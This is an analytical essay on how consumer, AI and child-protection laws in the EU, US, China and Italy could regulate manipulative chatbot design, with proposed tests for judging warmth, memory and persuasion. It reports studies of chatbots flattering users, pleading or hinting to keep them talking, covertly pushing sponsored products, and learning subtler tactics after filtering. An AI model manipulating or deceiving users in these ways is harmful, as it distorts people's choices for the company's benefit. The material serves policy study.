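Under Article 5(1)(a) and (b), harm counts only if it results from somebody's distorted behaviour. The European Commission therefore concluded that these provisions don't cover systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people, which do obvious harm but don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. This was the one possible gap in the ban that the review identified. For scams, the Commission likewise wants a plausible causal link between the AI system and the loss. An assessor who finds that an AI companion's users are unhappy would still have to show that the companion changed what they did and that the change hurt them.

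### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would fill much of the gap between Article 25 and the AI Act. It would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital markets. Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way.

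EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface. That would include ChatGPT and every companion app sold to Europeans. A regulator would need to show only that distortion is likely, not that harm occurred. For some cross-border infringements, the Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

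A chatbot's sentences seem to be part of its interface, since they are most of what the user sees. The proposal's separate article on addictive design, Article 17, also lists certain AI interactions alongside autoplay and endless scrolling, which suggests that its drafters think of a chatbot's behaviour as design. But the term "online interface" dates from the era of web pages, and a company could still argue that it covers only the text box and the buttons. The Parliament and the member states could usefully settle the point.

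They haven't yet taken positions on the proposal. Once they agree on a text, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and nobody can rely on Article 10 until then.

### When staying counts as a decision

The proposal's definition of a transactional decision may matter more for chatbots than the ban itself. Consumer law has mostly concerned decisions about buying, paying and cancelling. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that Article 3(3) would also cover the decision to continue using a service, which they describe as a clarification of existing law. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive took the same view, but guidance doesn't bind a court.

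A chatbot might answer a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. The user buys nothing, and the hint isn't a lie if the chatbot then says something. But under the proposed definition, staying in the conversation counts as a decision, and De Freitas and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that the hint changes that decision.

The law would cover flattery indirectly. Whether to apologise to your brother would still not be a transactional decision, but whether to use the model again would be, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to reuse the flattering model. The regulator could therefore bring a case about flattery's effect on repeat use but not about its effect on the quarrel, which would be the wrong priority if the quarrel matters more.

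The definition fits some engagement features badly, because someone who opens an app forty times a day out of habit may not be deciding anything. The proposal deals with such features mainly through Article 17. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights, sums up that article in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* as a duty to provide an off switch. She asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could still be unlawful under the general ban if users can turn it off. The proposal doesn't settle this. Such a feature should probably be possible to challenge under the ban, because most people never open the settings page and a company could otherwise legally manipulate them.

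| Test | What the design must affect | Harm required | Applies to a private chat with an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, unfairness | Consumers' welfare, in a way they can't reasonably avoid | Substantial injury that benefits don't outweigh | Yes |
| DSA, Article 25 | Free and informed decisions | None | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A decision, through manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant | Yes |
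| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The behaviour of people with certain vulnerabilities | Significant | Yes |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10(1) | Economic behaviour, including continued use | None | Yes, if adopted |

### What would people otherwise have done?

All of the European tests compare what people did with what they would have done without the distortion. The undistorted case is often easy to picture in a shop, because the alternative to a hidden fee is a visible one. It is much harder to picture a chatbot that influences nobody.

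Where there is an agreed alternative, experiments can put a number on "otherwise". Suppose a share *a* of people take some decision with the disputed design, and a share *b* take it with the alternative. Then of the people who took the decision with the disputed design, at least

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

would not have taken it with the alternative. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 26% accepted a data protection plan under mild dark patterns and 11% accepted it when they could simply say yes or no, so the mild patterns account for at least 58% of the acceptances. For the aggressive version, the figure is 74%.

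Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment offers three possible alternatives to the persuasive chatbot, namely random choice, the search page and the neutral chatbot.

| Version of the chatbot | Compared with random choice | Compared with the search page | Compared with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to persuade | 67% | 63% | 56% |
| Instructed to persuade and to hide it | 51% | 45% | 34% |

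(Each figure is the minimum share of sponsored choices that the chatbot's persuasion explains. They all carry sampling error.)

Most people who chose a sponsored book with the openly persuasive chatbot would have chosen something else, whichever alternative the regulator uses for comparison. For the chatbot that hid its persuasion, that share ranges from about a third to just over half, depending on the alternative. No EU rule sets a minimum percentage, but a company's lawyers would argue for using the neutral chatbot as the comparison.

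There is no obvious alternative design against which to judge a product's warmth. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, the median model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than their unaltered model. A new product exactly as warm as that median shows no distortion when compared with its rivals, but it is a little too warm compared with the unaltered model and far too warm compared with the coldest version. The unaltered model isn't neutral either, since its developers trained it to talk in a certain way. And if regulators measured every product against the market, the whole market could grow warmer without any company breaking the rule.

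### Can a plain version serve as the baseline?

In practice, a regulator can compare the product as sold with a version that lacks the feature she objects to, so she doesn't need a perfectly neutral chatbot. Companies make such comparisons every week in A/B tests without worrying about whether the older version was neutral. This works well when the feature is a separate line at a moment of decision, such as "one more thing" in a farewell or the sales talk in a book recommendation, because removing it still leaves a farewell or a list of books.

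It works less well for features present throughout the conversation, because a plain reply also has effects. Cheng and colleagues' participants tended to take neutral replies for agreement, and one of De Freitas and colleagues' control farewells may have put people off by being curt. If someone writes that her father has died and the chatbot only lists the steps for registering the death, the lack of sympathy won't feel neutral to her.

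An experiment also can't show which of two versions distorts users' choices. For example, 45% of people using a debt-advice chatbot might phone their lender when its tone is gentle, 30% when it is plain and 20% when it is stern. With the plain version as the baseline, the gentle one would have caused a third of its users' calls. Yet most of those users probably had good reason to phone, and the plain version may simply have failed to get them past their dread. The comparison measures how much the tone influences users, but not whether that influence is objectionable, which the Commission's guidelines try to answer with their account of lawful persuasion.

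One way to tell whether a choice was distorted is to ask users afterwards. Salvi and colleagues came close to this when they revealed which books were sponsored. In the persuasion groups, only about one in seven of the users who had kept their book then gave it up. Persuasion explains more than half of the sponsored choices when compared with the neutral chatbot, but it looks like a much smaller problem when measured by regret. Regret probably understates the problem, because people tend to stand by their choices, but a company would still be entitled to cite it.

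For time spent with a chatbot, the user's own plans may be a better baseline than another version of the product. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to companies testing how to keep people online "beyond our intentions", and an assessor can measure those intentions. The assessor could ask people at the start of a week how much they plan to use a companion chatbot, then compare that with how much they use it. People might also use a helpful assistant more than they planned because they discover new uses for it, so the assessor would have to ask at the end of the week whether they were glad they spent the extra time. People are bad at predicting their own habits, and some always plan to spend less time on their phones than they do, but a company can't dismiss the result by arguing over what a neutral chatbot would sound like.

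Another response is to focus less on the user and more on the company. DSA Observatory (2026), in a policy brief written before the proposal appeared, called for the law to specify that a trader breaches its duty of professional diligence when it exploits "digital asymmetry", the advantage that companies have over users online. A regulator could then start from the company's records, such as a plan to send pleading messages to users the system had identified as lonely. This wouldn't entirely remove the need for a baseline showing what people would otherwise have done, because the current directive's general clause requires both a breach of diligence and a material distortion of behaviour.

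### Small harms and slow ones

A hypothetical companion app has ten million users who each say goodbye once a day. If a parting hook keeps them for 80 seconds longer, as it did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, each user loses about eight hours a year and together they lose 81 million, though the effect would probably fade as people got used to the hook. Each user's loss is small, but under the American test the total might amount to a substantial injury if a court accepted lost leisure as an injury. The AI Act would almost certainly not cover the hook, since nobody suffers significant harm. The proposed Digital Fairness Act fits best, because the regulator would only have to show that the hook was likely to change people's decision to stay.

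According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimated in its impact assessment that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 a year for each of about 450 million Europeans.

Harm can also be concentrated in a few people, which an average hides. Suppose a chatbot behaves well with 98% of its users, but among the other 2% it raises the share who stop taking their medication from 1% to 31%. Across all users, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.6%. An experiment would need about 5,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, but a few dozen would be plenty if the assessor knew which users to recruit. The AI Act suits this case better than the last one, because significant harm to one person can be enough to meet its harm requirement.

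Consumer law can judge a practice by its effect on vulnerable people rather than on the average consumer, and the proposal would change who counts as vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the new wording, which adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer’s judgment" to disability, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Bereavement might well qualify, but ordinary loneliness or exhaustion might not be grave enough, although either can change how a person responds to a chatbot that says it needs them.

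Slow harm is the hardest to prove. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. He is writing about the KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026 that would require companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The word "likely" allows a regulator to act before the harm is complete, but the regulator still needs evidence for the prediction. Kirk and colleagues found that signs of attachment grew over a month while emotional health stayed the same. That could be the start of dependency or people getting used to something they like, and a month isn't long enough to tell which.

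The companies could find out most easily, by keeping a small, random group of users on a plainer version for a year and tracking them alongside other users. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. That data could include records of how people's use changes over many months. Most companion apps are far too small for designation, so researchers have no such right to their data.

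In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, asked for two changes that would spare regulators much of this work: protection from unfair practices "regardless of the harm they may cause", and a requirement that businesses prove they comply once consumers signal a possible problem. The second is reasonable where the company holds all the evidence. But no company can prove that its chatbot will never make anyone dependent, so the duty would have to be narrower, such as producing a year-long comparison with a plainer version and explaining what the company did about the results.

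## Rules that ban named designs without proof of effect

The FTC won its ruling against Amazon without showing what customers would otherwise have done, because ROSCA sets the order of steps an online seller must follow. Lawmakers can similarly ban other designs by name, sometimes only for children. The regulator then has to prove only that the company used the banned design.

Since 2005, Annex I of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has listed practices that are unfair in all circumstances, whatever their effect on the average consumer. Some entries come close to covering AI products. One bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid placement. It might apply to a shop that used the unlabelled chatbot from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, if a court accepted that a chatbot's recommendation is a search result. Another bans telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood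 is at risk unless the consumer buys. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to cancel applies much the same pressure, but the entry doesn't cover it because the chatbot isn't claiming that a job or livelihood is at risk.

### The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist

The European Commission's proposal would keep the old entries and, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, add a part to Annex I for deceptive design. Two days before the Commission published the proposal, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported what the new part might contain. The table lists the ten entries in the leaked draft, with an estimate of how each might apply to a chatbot.

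| Design in the leaked draft | Possible example in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | The user has to argue with the chatbot to cancel |
| Hiding prices or renewal terms | The chatbot offers an upgrade without mentioning that it renews |
| Falsely suggesting that there is no alternative | The chatbot says only the paid plan will let them keep talking |
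| False or unfounded claims about availability or popularity | The chatbot invents a number of happy subscribers |
| Repeated scarcity warnings during checkout | A shopping assistant keeps mentioning low stock |
| Preselected extras | A shopping assistant adds a warranty to the basket |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | The chatbot sounds hurt when the user declines an upgrade |
| Constant pressure to change a choice already made | The chatbot goes on pleading after the user has cancelled |
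| Confusing double negatives | The chatbot asks whether she would "prefer not to decline" |
| Misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user | The phone shows a message from "Jessie" |

The published proposal keeps the blacklist. At the launch, digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the example of a shop falsely claiming that only five items are left (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Her example matches the leaked entry on availability, but the Commission may have reworded other entries after the leak, so a company should rely on the published annex.

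The last entry may matter most for companion apps, which send messages to bring users back. A company could argue that its notification isn't misleading, because the companion really has written something. That argument is weaker if the notification looks just like one from a friend.

Nothing in the leaked list clearly covers flattery, a warm manner or the hint of "one more thing". In February 2026, the civil-liberties network EDRi (2026) had asked that the blacklist include "emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure or distort decision-making". This would cover far more of what chatbots do, but a regulator would have to prove that the framing was manipulative and that the company designed it to pressure people or distort their decisions, and a blacklist is supposed to make such proof unnecessary.

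The Commission could add entries later by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given by the legislature. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether new outright bans are too important to leave to the Commission. The whole Act may not be binding until 2030, the latest date in the timetable that Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give in *Digitalregeln*.

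### Why some bans cover only minors

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children, such as endless scrolling and daily streaks, while its Digital Fairness Act would let adults turn them off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two acts are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

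Asked why adults wouldn't get the same ban, Virkkunen said that many of them like these features. She mentioned streaks in exercise and language-learning apps, which count how many days in a row someone has practised. Streaks show the problem with banning designs by name. A streak can help one person finish a Spanish course and keep another opening an app she no longer enjoys, and a ban would apply to both. Lawmakers are more willing to override a child's preference than an adult's, so they worry less about banning too much for children.

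Domínguez de Olazábal told Ströbele Romero that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, with extra protection for children where they need it. She also objects that rules only for minors lead to age checks in more places. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, finds the proposal inconsistent because it would protect vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices but still let companies sell them loot boxes (paid random prizes in games).

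The research on chatbots gives little reason to limit these bans to users under 18. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of attachment grow over a month in a study that enrolled only adults. Children may well be more susceptible, but the study can't show whether they are.

### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It sets a minimum age for social media, but for chatbots it mostly regulates how they behave with children. Many children already use chatbots. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and teenagers. Of those aged 11 and 12, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Based on parents' estimates, the figure was 26%. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

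Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh sets out its main requirements:

- Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies don't have to do the monitoring.
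- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game may not switch itself on or appear prominently. The service may not encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

The rules on placement are easy to check, because an assessor can open the app with a teenager's account and look. The rule on relationships is much harder to check. It names a kind of design, simulated friendship, but bans it only if dependency is likely, so someone still has to predict the effect. Virkkunen described the proposal more broadly, saying that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reported.

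Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises always to be there and invites her to come back when she feels misunderstood. Each message looks harmless, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Steady empathy and agreement can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one. The same behaviour may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently.

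He also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, the source of much of this behaviour. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the article covers a system's behaviour as well as its features. A company probably couldn't escape the rule by showing that nobody wrote the line "I missed you".

### The memory problem

The limit on memory is closer to a pure ban, because it applies whether or not the memory has made a child dependent. The proposal's recital 32 justifies the limit on the grounds that a chatbot that remembers collects sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time.

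Memory can also protect a child. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has thought about killing himself, and on Tuesday asks it how many tablets are in a packet of painkillers. A chatbot with no memory of Monday's conversation may simply answer. Article 14 allows for such cases by letting the chatbot use earlier conversations where safety requires it.

The exception resolves the objection in principle but is awkward to apply. The company must store Monday's conversation to use it on Tuesday, often before anyone can tell which remarks will matter. It can easily flag an explicit mention of suicide but might miss the significance of a remark about giving away a favourite guitar. A cautious company might delete too much, while one that wants its chatbot to seem attentive might classify nearly everything as relevant to safety. One reasonable design would store warning signs separately,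 where they could trigger an offer of help but never feed into ordinary chat.

Memory may also be the wrong feature to restrict. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, memory had little effect, while warmth made even a model without memory feel more personalised. If children respond similarly, a company could obey the memory rule and keep most of their attachment by making its chatbot warmer.

The rule also doesn't seem to limit what a chatbot can use within one very long conversation. A bill in the US Congress includes a finding that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards and make harmful replies to minors more likely. A child who keeps the same chat open for a week could therefore face that risk even if the chatbot remembers nothing from other chats.

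### Companion laws in American states

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, wrote in May that very few countries had put forward laws on AI companions. Several American states already had such laws, and Connecticut now does too, with SB 5.

| Law | Status | Main requirements | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours; a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
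| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A notice where a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human; a suicide procedure; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content | Users who suffer an injury, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Signed in March 2026, in force from January 2027 | Notices and a suicide procedure; for minors, a ban on listed engagement techniques | The attorney general and injured users, under the state's consumer-protection law |

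New York and California mostly require companies to add things such as notices, rather than change how the companion talks to users. An early version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, but legislators removed that part before passing it. The required notices probably do little to limit the companion's influence. The curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested worked after five minutes, long before a three-hour reminder would appear. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery was just as effective when people thought it came from an AI.

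Washington's law is the clearest American example of a list of forbidden techniques. With minors, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from, among other things,

- prompting the user to return for emotional support,
- praising the user excessively to build attachment,
- simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave,
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents, and
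- presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

Jessie's plea that she needs the user fits the third of these almost exactly. The hint of "one more thing" kept people much longer, but it expresses no guilt or distress, so a regulator would have to rely on vaguer wording to cover it.

These laws also have to define a companion. A product meets New York's definition only if it remembers earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could remove the unprompted questions and argue that it no longer sells a companion. A report by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) concludes that separating companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and features.

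British ministers face the same problem of definition. They plan to keep children from chatbot features designed for sexual interaction, but the law firm CMS reports that critics worry a ban based on a chatbot's primary purpose would miss general companion apps. The government also intends to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots more widely. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that this second plan would also cover the big general-purpose products. Regulating the feature wherever it appears would solve the problem of definition only if someone can say what an intimate functionality is.

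ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, argues that parental controls accommodate differences between children better than blanket bans do. The French survey is a reason for caution about relying on them, because parents can't easily supervise use they don't know about. Whitford (2026) describes a bill from two Democrats in the US House that would require developers to disable harmful features for minors and to assess regularly whether their products foster emotional dependence.

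### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's rules go further, and many of them protect adults too. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and final measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and give them an easy way to leave. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

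That last ban is simpler than the KIDS Act's rule on relationships, because a regulator doesn't have to predict dependency. It is also cruder, because it would rule out a virtual grandmother who helps a child practise Cantonese, however little the child depends on her.

Other parts of the draft need much more evidence to enforce. The draft prohibited companies from designing products with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. To prove that a company had such a goal, a regulator needs product plans and target metrics, or at least an employee willing to talk. A company whose chatbot became clingy through training could say it never had that goal.

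### What Italy fined Replika for

The best-known penalty against a companion company came under none of these laws. In April 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. People often cite this as a case about emotional manipulation, but the Garante based the fine on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found that Luka

- had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data,
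- had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and
- had no effective age checks, although it said that minors couldn't use the service.

The violations behind the fine were the lack of a proper legal basis, a clear notice and working age checks, and none of them depended on how affectionate Replika was. The fine is understandably mistaken for a ruling on Replika's affectionate design, because the Garante was worried about the risks to children and emotionally fragile people when it first blocked Replika from processing Italians' data in February 2023.

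So the case is a poor precedent for anyone who objects to a chatbot's manner. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which draws on tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI, likewise finds that the GDPR and other EU laws show promise against designs that cause dependency but are limited in practice.

### When a list is the right tool

The best argument for lists of banned designs is that they make violations easier to prove. A regulator who has to prove distortion might need an experiment with more than a thousand people in each group, but she can prove that a screen uses a banned confusing double negative with a screenshot. Lists also help designers, who can check a screen against a list before launch but can't easily predict what a judge will think of the average consumer. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC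 supports the Digital Fairness Act partly because it would bring "clearer guardrails".

How much work a list of banned designs saves a regulator depends on its wording. The regulator can identify a double negative by looking at the screen, but needs the shop's stock records to show that a scarcity claim is false. Deciding whether a service is "disproportionately harder" to cancel requires a comparison, and deciding whether praise is "excessive" requires a view about how much praise someone deserved. A ban on designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" saves little work, because the regulator must still show a likely effect on users.

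Chatbots are even harder to check because their wording varies. A regulator can check a cancel button once, but a chatbot may plead with a user to stay in one goodbye and not in the next hundred. If it pleaded in 1% of goodbyes, a tester who said goodbye 300 times would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no pleas. On an app with ten million goodbyes a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 pleas daily. A ban on a phrase must therefore either set a tolerated rate or, as in Washington, require reasonable measures, in which case the parties will argue about what is reasonable.

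Lists also miss new designs, and AI systems can develop these without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues' booking model switched to a subtler tactic after they filtered its training data. Similarly, if a company trained a companion chatbot to keep people talking and filtered out every technique on Washington's list, the chatbot would probably learn an effective one that isn't on the list, such as a cliffhanger. The DSA Observatory makes a related point in urging the EU to address the root cause of unfair design "rather than isolated symptoms".

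Such rules can also catch designs that help people. Suppose a 13-year-old uses two general chatbots for her maths homework. One remembers that she mixes up numerators and denominators, and its explanations are nearly always right. The other remembers nothing and is often wrong in a confident tone. The KIDS Act's memory rule would be a problem only for the first, which deserves far more of her trust. The second chatbot's maker could advertise that it complies with the Act, and parents might take that as a sign of quality.

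A fixed list therefore suits designs that almost never have an honest use and that an inspector can recognise without studying their effects. Examples include a chatbot's earnest claim to be human, a fake notification from a friend and, probably, pleading with someone who has already cancelled. Praise, warmth and memory don't belong on such a list, because the same feature can accompany good or bad advice. For these features, a regulator still needs a general ban like the one in Article 10(1), despite the difficulty of proving an effect.

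## Proposed tests for earned trust, applied to one product

Philosophers and lawyers have suggested other ways to judge features such as praise, warmth and memory, which don't suit a list of bans, and an assessor could try at least four. She could check whether

- trust survives when users learn how the company produced it,
- removing a cue reduces reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice,
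- users would endorse their beliefs and choices if they had more information and time, and
- the company acts loyally when its interests conflict with its users'.

Each test goes wrong in some cases, and the four can disagree about the same product.

### An invented pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chat assistant that answers questions about minor illnesses and medicines. The chain, the assistant and all the figures about them are invented. The assistant has a plain version, which is polite and brief, and a warm version, for which the company trained the model on friendlier conversations and scripted extra lines such as "I want you to feel better tonight".

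The company randomly assigned many customers to the two versions, and independent pharmacists marked the answers. The figures cover only questions where the advice differed from what the customer had planned to do, so everyone who followed it changed their plans.

| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 76% |
| Right advice that customers follow | 70% | 85% |
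| Wrong advice that customers follow | 40% | 70% |
| Right advice followed, per 100 questions | 80 × 0.70 = 56 | 76 × 0.85 = 64.6 |
| Wrong advice followed, per 100 questions | 20 × 0.40 = 8 | 24 × 0.70 = 16.8 |

Per 100 questions, customers using the warm version act on 8.6 more right answers and 8.8 more wrong ones. The four-point drop in accuracy is smaller than the 7.4-point average that Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained real models to be warm. The large rise in reliance is less realistic, since warmth has done little to raise trust in experiments so far.

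The assistant also recommends products. For one common painkiller, both versions show five brands with the same active ingredient. One brand pays the company for promotion and costs $4 more than the others, and neither version mentions the payment. With the plain version, 22% of buyers choose the sponsored brand, close to the 20% expected by chance. With the warm version, 38% do. The company tells a third group, who also use the warm version, that the brand pays for promotion and that the friendly lines are scripted. In that group, 24% choose the brand.

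### Does the trust survive disclosure?

The disclosure test adapts Immanuel Kant's 1795 claim that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them "is incompatible with publicity". Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives his example of a large state that wants to take over a small neighbour. It can't announce its principle, because the small states would unite against it. Similarly, a company's method of winning trust is suspect if it would stop working once users knew about it. A company that publishes its error rates to win trust can tell users that this is why it publishes them.

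To run the test, an assessor tells a random half of users how the company produced the cue and compares what the two halves do. The pharmacy has already done this for the painkiller. The warm version added 16 points to the sponsored brand's share, and disclosure removed 14 of them, so nearly all the extra sales depended on customers not knowing. But the company disclosed the payment and the script together. To find out which mattered, it would need to tell one group only about the payment and another only about the script. It would also have to measure separately whether customers who know about the script still follow the health advice.

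Trust can fall after disclosure even when people were right to trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, which doesn't show that the grades were any worse. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output, didn't prevent the drop. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, found that not every form of disclosure lowers trust, so an assessor should try several. She could also give users of the plain version an equally official-sounding notice and measure how much their trust falls.

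A bad method can also pass if people don't take in the disclosure. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by five percentage points even in the group that had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start. The drop was about as large in the two groups that had a persuasive chatbot and no labels. Apparently people had not fully taken in the labels. The assessor should therefore ask people afterwards what they understood.

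Another gap in Kant's test is that a practice can pass it and still be wrong. The encyclopedia points out that a state strong enough to fear nobody can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. The only pharmacy in a small town could likewise admit that it favours a sponsor and lose few customers.

Some good plans also fail if every detail is disclosed. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia, which achieves nothing if the police announce the date. The pharmacy's assistant might look for signs that someone is stockpiling painkillers, and publishing the signs would make them useless. The company can still publish the fact that it looks for stockpiling, so the assessor should disclose that policy and leave out such details.

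The philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed with Kant more deeply, since he thought some actions could be right only if they stayed secret. Someone who shares his view could defend "I want you to feel better tonight" by arguing that it calms frightened customers only while they think it is spontaneous. That defence is worth taking seriously for the comfort itself, but it doesn't justify the painkiller, where the secrecy mainly benefits the company.

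### Does removing the cue protect people from wrong advice?

Jacovi and colleagues suggested making a system less trustworthy and seeing whether trust falls. In the removal test, the assessor instead leaves the system alone and takes away the cue. The reason for removing it is that an explanation may persuade people just by being present, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites psychological research in which even poor explanations changed what people believed and did.

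Suppose users follow a share *c* of right advice and *w* of wrong advice with the cue, and *c*₀ and *w*₀ without it. The cue fails when

*w* − *w*₀ > *c* − *c*₀

which means that it narrows the gap between how often people follow right and wrong advice. The assessor needs a randomized comparison and an answer key. At the pharmacy, reliance rises by 30 points on wrong advice and by 15 on right advice, so the warm manner fails.

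Those two figures arise because the warm version halves the share of advice that users ignore, from 30% to 15% when the advice is right and from 60% to 30% when it is wrong. A cue unrelated to accuracy would also reduce both shares by the same proportion, so it seems fair to call the extra trust engineered.

A cue that fails the removal test isn't necessarily harmful, though. If the assistant were right 99% of the time and its warm manner had the same effect on reliance, customers would act on about 15 more right answers per 100 questions and only 0.3 more wrong ones. Banning the manner because it failed the test would then leave most customers worse off.

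The pharmacy's comparison also changes more than the tone, because retraining made the model less accurate. To isolate the tone, the company could rewrite the plain version's answers warmly without changing their content. If reliance rose as much as before, customers would act on 12 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions. In the original comparison, those two increases were roughly equal because the retrained model was less accurate.

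### Would users endorse the result?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging an AI's statements by where they lead people. He compares this with what the same people would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", which have two parts:

- someone has presented them with all the publicly available information relevant to the question, and
- they have had enough time to think it over.

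A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse in such conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move their choices further from those they would endorse in such conditions. The AI's intentions don't matter. Manipulation also doesn't have to be secret, because Tarsney thinks people can be harmed by manipulation they are fully aware of, as with some advertisements.

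Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. If she spent an afternoon reading the leaflets and published warnings, she would say 20%. An answer that moves her to 60% is deceptive, because it leaves her 40 points from that considered view instead of 30. An answer that moves her to 5% overshoots but isn't deceptive, because it leaves her only 15 points away.

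Tarsney calls the conditions only "semi-ideal" because he doesn't assume that people reason well or draw the right conclusions. If the standard were perfect rationality, developers would have to decide what a rational person believes, and that could justify an AI exaggerating the benefits of exercise to get people to exercise. He doesn't want AI systems to treat people that way. The weaker standard is also more practical to test, because researchers can give real people the information and the time and see what they say.

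The full test measures what people believe or choose before using the AI, what they believe or choose afterward, and what they endorse after studying the question. Tarsney himself says this is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies keep releasing new variants. He would leave much of the checking to other AI systems that flag misleading statements and add context.

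Testing is more manageable for one product with a narrow purpose. An assessor could pick the pharmacy's 40 most common questions and have 20 customers read about each for an hour, a total of 800 hours. Tarsney takes a quicker test from Evans and colleagues (2021), in which users ask the AI whether they would change their minds after a day's research. He objects that unwary users won't think to ask, and that a capable system might discourage them from asking.

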